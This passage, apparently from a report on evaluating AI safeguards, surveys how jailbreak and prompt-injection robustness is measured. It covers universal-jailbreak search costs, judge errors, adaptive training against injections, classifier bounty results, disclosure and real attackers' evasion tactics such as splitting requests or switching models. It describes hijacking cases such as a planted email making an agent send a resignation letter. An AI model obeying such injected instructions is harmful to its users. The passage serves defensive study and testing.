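Running every variant on every goal would take 540,000 attempts per model, so the team screened the variants first. They tried each variant on eight goals in each domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new goals in that domain, and if it worked on at least 12 of those, they tried it on all 72.

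| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost per random jailbreak found | Estimated cost to a sequential attacker, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

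The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

The expert's variants were far more successful than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of them were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random variants. Both sets mostly exploited the same weaknesses, since they did well in the same domains. The expert chose all 500 without adjusting them to any particular model, so a tester who could revise them in response to each model would probably have found more.

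### Two different costs

The average cost per universal jailbreak is what the team spent on a model divided by the number they found. They spent about $3,650 on the random search of Grok 4.5 and found 63, or about $58 each. But an attacker needs only one and has to make sure it works reliably. The average also counts minor variations on one idea as separate finds.

For the second figure, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tests variants one at a time. The attacker tries a variant on eight goals and drops it if it works on fewer than four. Otherwise the attacker makes 95 more attempts to confirm that it works at least 75% of the time, and stops at the first variant that passes. The expected cost is

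$$c\,(8+95s)\times\frac{V}{W}\times r,$$

where $c$ is the average price of an attempt, $s$ is the average chance that a variant passes the screen, $V$ is the number of variants, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both steps. The last factor, $r$, is 1 if the successful variants are all different and larger if many are near-duplicates, because an attacker who has not yet hit on the one idea that works must search for longer.

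Suppose each attempt costs two cents and 10% of the variants pass the screen. Each variant then takes 17.5 attempts on average, which costs 35 cents. If 10 of 1,000 variants would pass both steps, the attacker goes through 100 variants on average and spends $35. If near-duplicates make $r$ equal to 2, the expected cost doubles to $70.

The average cost per jailbreak found can differ greatly from the estimated cost to a sequential attacker. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that Grok's weakest domain, cyber, was "reachable for $24", which is the average cost per jailbreak found. The estimate for a sequential attacker in that domain is $206. FAR.AI also says in the announcement that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The full report does not support this, since it counts a jailbreak that works in a single domain and lists none for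 Grok 4.5 in biology.

FAR.AI's headline claim that costs varied more than a hundredfold compares the $58 average with the $14,200 floor. If both figures use the estimate for a sequential attacker, the floor is between 69 and 139 times Grok's cost, depending on the domain. This choice doesn't affect the ranking of the models. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula, the dollar amounts changed but the ranking stayed the same. For example, Grok's median cost across the domains was $122 with a screen of three goals and $925 with no screen.

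When no variant passes, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the team uses the rule of three and sets $W$ to about 3, which gives the $14,200 floor. They say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. That claim is too strong, because the formula estimates an average cost and a lucky attacker could succeed with the first variant. The floor is also the same for all four models in the domains where the models had no universal jailbreak, and it doesn't change for an attacker who skips the screen. The formula implies that it should depend on each model's prices and be much higher without the screen, so $14,200 is best treated as a rough common figure.

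Above all, the floor applies only to an attacker who draws variants at random from this pool. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods, which they say can work particularly well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. An adaptive attacker might need much less or much more than $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. In Franco's tests, an adaptive attack got harmful answers from that model on 5.0% of requests, which is well short of a universal jailbreak but shows that its safeguards sometimes fail.

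### Measuring effort in computation

Prices change, and an attempt takes much more computation with some methods than with others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it needs. The total includes operations for the target, the judge, any attacking model and any gradients. A model with $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens.

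A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken so far against the average computation used, with one point after each step of an attack. The curve can be summarised by the computation needed to break half the requests, or by the average risk the attacker gains per unit of computation.

The team tested small open models with three attacks, each limited to ten steps. GCG uses gradients, PAIR has an attacking model rewrite its prompt after reading each reply, and JailBroken picks at random from eight fixed templates. The table gives some of the results on HarmBench, with computation in trillions of operations.

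| Model | Attack | ASR per request after ten steps | Computation to break half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | GCG | 100% | 59.3 |
| | PAIR | 100% | 11.2 |
| | Templates | 100% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | GCG | 99% | 20.0 |
| | Templates | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GCG | 73% | 399.7 |
| | Templates | 94% | 22.8 |

On the Tulu model, all three attacks have the same attack success rate, but GCG takes 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to succeed on half the requests. A count of ten steps doesn't show this difference because each GCG step tries 128 possible suffixes on the model, while a template needs only one reply.

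The Qwen results suggest that size protects a model well against GCG but poorly against templates. Breaking half the requests with GCG takes 20 times as much computation on the 7B model as on the 0.5B model, compared with 2.8 times for templates. But most of the increase for GCG comes from running a larger model. The 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much computation even if the model is no harder to break. The fall in GCG's ASR from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is harder to break with GCG.

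Two models' curves can also cross. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Against PAIR, the extra training made the model less safe when the attacker had little computation and safer when the attacker had more. A single ASR would not show this, though a plot against the number of steps probably would too, because the models are the same size. Against GCG, the extra training raised the ASR after ten steps from 36% to 67%.

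Template attacks on the specially trained model needed about five times as much computation to succeed on half the harassment requests as on half the cybercrime requests. An overall figure for the model would therefore mislead a developer who is mainly worried about cybercrime.

These curves cover only the start of an attack. GCG ran for only ten steps, though researchers often run it for hundreds, so where it failed to break half the requests, it might have succeeded with more steps. None of the attacks was designed around a particular defence. Measuring computation also leaves out people's time, which UK AISI measures in expert hours and which may be the attacker's main expense. Someone who attacks a hosted model pays the company's prices, which may not be proportional to the number of operations.

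### When the judge is wrong

Testers depend on a judge to recognise a successful attack, whether they count attempts, dollars or operations. The judge makes a false positive when it counts a harmless response as a success, and a false negative when it misses a real success.

FAR.AI's automated judge uses a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to rate each response on whether it complies, whether it is relevant to the goal, and how many items it contains from a prepared list of harmful details. A response counts as a break only if it passes all three tests. Five team members labelled 600 responses by hand to check the judge. The judge had wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless responses (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 real breaks (23.6%).

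The true error rates may be somewhat higher. After the first round of labelling, the measured rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. The team then rechecked the responses on which the judge and the person had disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They didn't recheck any on which the two had agreed, so the review could remove errors from the count but not add any.

A judge with a false-positive rate of 2.3% will report about 23 false breaks in 1,000 harmless responses. These errors add only about two percentage points to an average, but they distort a search for the maximum far more, because the search keeps the highest-scoring responses and false breaks score above the other harmless ones. For example, if an attacker makes 100 attempts at each goal against a system that never gives a harmful answer, a judge whose errors are independent will report a break on about 90% of the goals. An attacking model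 that trains on the judge's scores can also learn to cause such errors. Testers should therefore check apparent breaks by hand, or with a second judge that the search never used.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on an average:

$$\text{expected ASR}=t\,a+f\,(1-a).$$

Here $a$ is the true ASR, $t$ is the share of real breaks that the judge detects, and $f$ is its false-positive rate. When the true ASR is low, false positives can make up most of the measured ASR. With FAR.AI's judge, a system that never broke would still have an expected measured ASR of 2.3%. That is more than the 1.4% Gray Swan reports for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, so a judge for such a test needs a much lower false-positive rate.

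FAR.AI's own count of universal jailbreaks is fairly safe from false positives. A variant that never worked would get one or two false breaks in 72 goals, far below the 54 (75%) it needs to count as universal. Missed breaks matter more because, according to the formula, a jailbreak has to work about 98% of the time for this judge to score it at 75%.

In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 real breaks and made no false positives. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and fall short of the bar, though the miss rate comes from a small sample and probably differs between jailbreaks. The misses may help explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology, but they can't be the whole explanation. Ten of the expert's variants reached the bar in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3, and the companies blocked more than 80% of the plain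 biological requests before their models produced any text.

Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not affect the ranking, because its error rates were similar across models. But they could measure its miss rate only on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, because the samples from the two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, contained no real breaks to miss. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the large gap between the companies, but its miss rate on the stronger models is unknown.

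### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and the judge must measure that quantity equally well in both cases. Failing the first condition is like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

One published comparison made this mistake, reporting an ASR of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG on the same model. For each request, Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses under different settings and kept the one that a scoring program rated most harmful. GCG got one response, using the suffix it had reached after 500 steps. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses would include at least one success 98% of the time, so the two ASRs do not show which method is better.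 A fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its search worked.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt in one set of totals on its tracker, which covers 26 models and shows 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Someone who succeeds with the tenth message of a conversation adds one break and ten attempts to those totals, but would have a success rate of 100% in a study that counts whole conversations.

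The goals have to be comparable too. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined are harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged only one of the ten requests in the political activity category a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The study that compiled the requests had reported that 31% to 52% succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model, but much of that success was models helping with harmless requests. FAR.AI's goals are better in this respect. When the team asked the four flagship models to classify the 360 goals, three rated or blocked all of them as harmful, and Grok 4.5 did so for 359.

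A judge can distort a comparison even when it is equally accurate on both systems. Suppose two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, it detects 76% of real breaks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses, so the measured ASR is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured ASR is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study where this happened. Two judges often mistook a safe way of responding for a harmful one, mainly on Claude 2.1. Attacks that add strings of odd characters may cause a similar problem, because they can make a model produce confused text that a judge mistakes for compliance.

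Testers who want comparable success rates should use the same goals, number of attempts and definition of success, and check the judge separately on each system and attack. For adaptive tests, they should also give the attacker the same feedback and time to prepare.

### What a low success rate can hide

An ASR gives every jailbreak equal weight, whether it gets a model to repeat a textbook or to give real help with a weapon. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks more like software flaws, based on how much capability each one unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. FAR.AI checks that a response is specific and relevant, but not that it is correct, so some of the breaks it counts may be of little use to an attacker.

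A low ASR may also come from refusing honest users, since a system that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that testers can mistake such refusals for robustness and recommends including harmless requests in the test. Neither Franco nor Timm and colleagues included any. Timm and colleagues found that Anthropic's filters blocked every plain harmful request to Claude Fable 5 before the model produced any text, but they did not test whether the filters also block harmless requests from people such as chemistry students or a company's security staff.

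A small rate of false refusals can affect many people because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that stops 99 of the harmful requests has an ASR of 1%. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it turns away about 10,000 of them a day, which the ASR doesn't measure.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common attack techniques are used. The index penalises a model that refuses everything, but its designers must decide how much weight to give each kind of error. For example, if one system has an attack success rate of 2% and refuses 20% of harmless requests, while another has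 an attack success rate of 8% and refuses 1%, the second scores better when both errors count equally. A company that offers homework help would probably prefer the second system, but one whose model could help someone make a biological weapon might prefer the first. Readers can choose their own weights only if testers publish both rates.

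## Testing when the defence also changes

An attack success rate (ASR) describes a system on the day of the test. Companies keep changing their deployed systems, often because someone has found an attack, and every change makes the earlier result less reliable. Most studies avoid this problem by freezing the defence while the attack adapts. A company that wants to know whether its product is getting safer has to test it again after each update.

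### Old attacks and new searches

Suppose testers find an email that makes an assistant print HACKED. They trace the failure to a filter that reads only the first 500 words of a message. The developer changes the filter to read the whole message, and the testers then run two tests. In the replay, they resend that email along with every other attack that has ever worked. In the fresh search, they attack the updated assistant from scratch, with the same feedback and budget as before.

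The replay is a static test, so it shows little more than whether the known weaknesses are fixed. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe training Gemini 2.5 to resist injections that try to send a user's private data to an attacker. When they replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one.

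They then ran TAP and two other search algorithms on the new model. In Actor-Critic, one model rewrites an injection using another model's advice. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the harmful action more likely. The table gives the share of held-out conversations in which each algorithm's best injection succeeded.

| Where the injection was | Algorithm | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
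|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, so the training helped. But TAP still hijacked the calendar assistant almost every time, and Shi and colleagues write that the replay alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness. The replay's 18% is an average over many old injections and five tools, while 94.6% is the success rate of the best new injection for one tool, and an attacker would also use the best one available.

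A fresh search can't replace the replay, because it can miss attacks that work. Shi and colleagues also tried the three algorithms against eight defences for Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, injections developed against the undefended model did better than those developed against the defended one. They suspect that some defences gave the search a poor signal to follow without making the model much safer, as obfuscated gradients did for image classifiers.

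Skipping the replay can leave a new model open to a known attack. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The model refused every harmful request the testers sent plainly. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request without any changes and took about 15 minutes. A replay before release would have caught it. DeepSeek can still change the service it hosts, but it cannot patch copies that other people have downloaded, so both tests matter most before the weights are released.

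An update can pass both tests by making a system less useful. So developers also need to run the old and new versions on the same harmless tasks, much as differential AST runs two systems on the same disturbances.

### Training with the attacker in the loop

Developers often update a model by training it on attacks that succeeded against the previous version. For Gemini 2.5, Google used search algorithms to find successful prompt injections and another model to write thousands of variations on them. It paired these with responses that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. The attacks in a stored set like this do not change as the model learns from them.

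The alternative is to keep an attacker searching for new attacks on the current model throughout training, as image researchers did. Madry and colleagues set out the objective in 2018. Adapted to language models, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{a\in A} L(\theta,x,a)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a task, and $A$ is the set of attacks that the threat model allows. The loss $L$ is high when attack $a$ succeeds or the model fails to do the task. For each task, the attacker looks for the attack with the highest loss. The developer adjusts the weights to minimise the average of these worst losses. Training on a stored list of attacks replaces $A$ with that list.

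Suppose three styles of injection succeed 90%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the developer trains the model only on the most successful. That style's success rate drops to 5%, and replaying the stored attacks makes the defence look excellent, but an attacker who switches styles still succeeds 30% of the time. If training included an attacker that adapts to the model, it would make the same switch, and the model would have to learn to resist the other styles too. Even so, as with images, the model learns to resist only the kinds of attack that this attacker finds.

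### OpenAI's automated attackers

In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that users were soon posting prompt injections that worked on it. OpenAI said at the time that it had built systems to detect and block new attacks quickly.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning. Before settling on an injection, the model can test it on a simulated agent and read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. OpenAI hopes this advantage will let it find attacks before anyone else does.

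In one attack, the model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all users. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent now catches the resignation email and asks the user what to do. This result comes from replaying one attack, and OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can check the improvement only by attacking Atlas themselves.

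OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for causing real failures, and the defenders earned theirs for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. A defender that refused everything would therefore have done badly.

This kind of training, called self-play, comes close to the min-max objective, but GPT-5.6 did not go through all of it. OpenAI used GPT-Red to write injections for GPT-5.6's training after GPT-Red had finished its own training, so GPT-Red was no longer learning as GPT-5.6 learned to resist it.

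The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of such attacks, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

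### Held-out attackers

A model trained against one attacker may learn to recognise that attacker's habits. If the attacker always writes long, formal messages, the model may learn to resist those and still obey a short, casual one. Testers can detect this overfitting with a held-out attacker, one not used in training. If the usual attacker succeeds 1% of the time and the held-out one 30%, the model has mostly learned to resist the usual attacker. The held-out attacker must be capable and should work differently from the usual one, because a copy would probably share its habits.

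OpenAI measured the 0.05% figure on scenarios held out of training, but GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and the test. The figure is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol resists GPT-Red, but much weaker evidence that it resists other attackers.

OpenAI did more to check that GPT-Red had not overfitted to the models it trained against. In a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. Resisting such a strong attacker is some evidence of robustness, though other attackers might still succeed. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

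Google held out some tools from Gemini 2.5's training, including the calendar, but used the same three attack algorithms for training and testing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call the protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable". Holding out one algorithm would at least have let them estimate the protection against one unfamiliar attack.

### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

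Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples of allowed and forbidden content, which another model writes from a list of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that 183 people attacked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation, so Anthropic built a lighter version and invited the public to attack it for a week in February 2025.

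The challenge had eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and for five days nobody got through all eight questions. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, and it did not investigate suspicious users as it would in a real product. Participants also had an automated grader that told them whether an answer was good enough, and a real attacker would not have one.

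*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts later attacks on this design into two kinds. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent to the input filter. Others had the model disguise its answer, which the output filter could not always interpret because it checked the answer without the question. Two such attacks also made the model less capable, cutting Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

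The team replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This design used 50% more computation, so they added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on values the protected model has already computed.

Human testers attacked each design afresh. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

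| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computation (old design = 100) | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in computation is large and clear, but the evidence that the final version is safer than the old design is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and there would be a more than 10% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. The protected models also differed between rounds, and the team changed some of the questions and prizes.

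Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the system published in 2025. Their own measurement of the old design, 0.073%, suggests a much smaller improvement.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. Experts outside the programme, who were in effect held-out attackers, did find one, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing. Outsiders can't repeat these private exercises, though they can attack Anthropic's products, as FAR.AI did for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

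### Patching from one example

A developer who can't prevent every jailbreak might still block each new one before it does much harm. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on six known types of jailbreak. The defender received one successful example of each type, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example for different harmful requests. The defender then trained an input filter on these variations and on harmless requests.

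The updated filter cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 99.6% on new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% on altered versions it had not seen, such as a request in Morse code when the example had used a different cipher. Across both sets of attacks, the average ASR was 12% when the filter trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it trained with the full set of variations.

The researchers chose the altered versions themselves rather than letting an attacker study the updated filter and look for a way round it. They warn that attackers who know how the patching works might exploit it. Their method also depends on the developer being able to recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. Patching comes too late if one harmful answer is enough to cause a disaster, but it can help more when an attacker needs many answers over several weeks.

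Companies have since adopted parts of this approach. Anthropic can revise the rules behind its classifiers and generate new training examples, and OpenAI uses attacks it sees in use to help update Atlas. Neither company has published a test in which attackers and a rapidly patched defence keep responding to each other.

### Bounties and disclosure

A company has to know about an attack to patch it, and many companies make attacks hard to report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

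OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless the company consents to disclosure. An outsider who finds an attack this way may therefore be unable to tell anyone whether the fix worked, or to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies also generally do not publish the rules they use to grade the severity of reports.

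Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can report one for Claude Fable 5 without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

Google argues that jailbreaks are a poor fit for such programmes because fixing them takes long-term work by people from several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support that reply for familiar attacks, but Google's results with Gemini 2.5 show how much vulnerability can remain after a large effort. A quick patch is still useful while the longer work continues.

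Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and allow publication after a limited period. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Publishing how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak would let outsiders judge the patching as well as the defence.

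### Bans and monitoring

A company can also respond to the attacker instead of the attack, by watching for suspicious behaviour and closing accounts. A test that sends each attack once, with no record of who sent it, will miss the effect of these measures. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, therefore measure whole sessions. They score a defence by

$$V=(1-\lambda)Q+\lambda R,$$

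where $Q$ is the share of attackers who never succeed during a session, $R$ is the share of ordinary users who get through a session without being blocked, and $\lambda$ sets how much the developer cares about users' convenience relative to security.

Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, a 60% chance of setting off an alarm and a 20% chance of failing unnoticed. An attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed. If the company ends the session at the third alarm, the attacker's chance falls to $1-0.75^3$, or 58%. A quieter attack might succeed only 10% of the time but also set off an alarm only 10% of the time. Its chance of succeeding before the third alarm is $1-0.5^3$, or 88%, even though it would look weaker in a test of single attempts.

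In late 2024, Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players of Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. Ending a session after three alarms would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all the individual defences, because the players behind them had usually set off alarms earlier.

However, the researchers applied this rule to recorded sessions after the players had finished, so the 75% comes from a static test of a defence that adapts. Players who knew about the limit might have made more careful attempts, or opened a new session after two alarms. It is also uncertain how often the limit would lock out ordinary users, because the researchers built those users' sessions by drawing at random from 60 prompts written to look suspicious. A company could get better evidence by enforcing the limit during a live test, letting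 attackers open new accounts at a realistic cost, and counting how many real customers are locked out.

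## How closely the tests resemble real attacks

A test can resemble a real attack in the attacker's goals and resources, in the inputs, in the system under test, and in what happens when an attack succeeds. In Gandalf, people tried to get a password out of a live chatbot. The inputs were realistic because people wrote them, but the consequences were not, because the password was worth nothing. A gradient attack on a bare open model may be unrealistic in all four respects and still show a researcher that a defence doesn't work. A company that wants to know how much trouble to expect needs a test that more closely resembles real attacks.

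### How real attackers behave

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included a Russian espionage group, data thieves, surveillance contractors and weapons engineers. Anthropic chose notable cases from those it had caught, so they show what some attackers do, but not how often attackers in general do it.

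The attackers mostly used old methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords, exploiting unpatched devices and phishing. Several used attack software that anyone can download. Anthropic says that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique. That fairly describes the kinds of attack, though one activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites.

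The attackers had several easy ways to continue after Claude refused a request. A user with links to the Chinese police reworded a request and got guidance on suppressing dissent, including the names of ten private citizens. An Iranian malware developer split projects into web-development tasks that looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently against the split-up tasks.

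Other attackers switched models. One platform served life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, including some who planned to make a virus more transmissible. Its developers programmed it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Before releasing this feature, they ran a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. In another case, a bird flu researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, because stronger safeguards protected the better ones. Anthropic estimates that this researcher got mainly clerical help, so switching to a weaker model can greatly reduce the help an attacker gets.

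Two cases look much like the automated tests described earlier. An AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful techniques on a much larger scale. This resembles FAR.AI's static sweep. The Russian group's method was fully adaptive. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt any that was detected until it evaded them, though the group was targeting antivirus software rather than a language model.

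In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, and only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network. The share the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. A test built around last year's typical attacker may therefore already be too easy.

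These counts cover what attackers asked for, but not how they got past refusals. Neither the counts nor the case studies show what share of attackers revise a failed attack, copy a public one or switch models. Attackers do all three, but any ranking by frequency would be a guess.

### The argument about gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers don't compute gradients. Their case material includes 100 "evasive" phishing pages and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* adds that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors make blind changes, which require no queries or knowledge of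 the model.

The lack of known attacks that use gradients is weaker evidence that attackers don't use them than it seems, because an attacker can compute gradients privately on a similar model and the defender sees only the finished file or web page. But there is also another reason to expect few such attacks, since an attacker who can get in with a stolen password has no reason to try anything harder.

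The main reply is that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, a point Athalye and colleagues made in 2018. Attacks also become easier to carry out once an expert has automated or published them.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated attack from 2026, works by trial and error, using only a filter's responses and no gradients. It looks for a prefix, text placed before a request that stops the filter from recognising the request as harmful. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, ran BPJ against the classifiers that protect the company's products. One run produced 135 prefixes. When the researchers added these to 25 harmful biology requests, the classifier let through 92% to 100% of the exchanges, depending on the model. These percentages include any exchanges in which the model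 itself refused.

Apruzzese and colleagues are probably still right that few real attackers compute gradients, but at least one real attacker, the Russian group, ran automated searches. Developers who test a finished product will therefore learn more from a strong black-box search than from a gradient attack.

### Where tests overstate or understate the danger

Testers often allow attackers unlimited queries and never ban them. This is generous compared with the access a curious customer has through one account, but not compared with what an organised group can get. One activist in Anthropic's case studies worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model. Anthropic also says that the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and switched to another pool of accounts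 when one was banned. Alibaba was collecting training data rather than seeking forbidden answers, but a limit of 800 queries would barely hinder an attacker with that kind of access.

The table compares common test conditions with what these attackers did.

| Condition in many tests | What real attackers did | Effect on the estimated danger |
|---|---|---|
| No bans and plenty of queries | Organised groups opened new accounts or stole keys | Overstates it for casual attackers, but much less for organised ones |
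| Full knowledge of the defence | Many found out what worked by trying | Overstates it until the design leaks |
| Thirty minutes to a few hours per attack | The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks | Understates it |
| A chat window | 80% of the 832 accounts misused Claude Code, a coding agent | Understates it |
| One conversation at a time | Weapons engineers split their work across many sessions | Understates it |
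| One model | The life-science platform sent refused requests to another company's model | Understates what the attacker can get overall |
| An attack on the AI system alone | Data thieves combined prompt injection with ordinary hacking | Understates it |

The 80% figure may be too high for attackers in general, because Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, and a coding agent tends to leave a fuller record than a short chat. Assuming that attackers have full knowledge is also a deliberate exaggeration, for the reasons Kerckhoffs gave.

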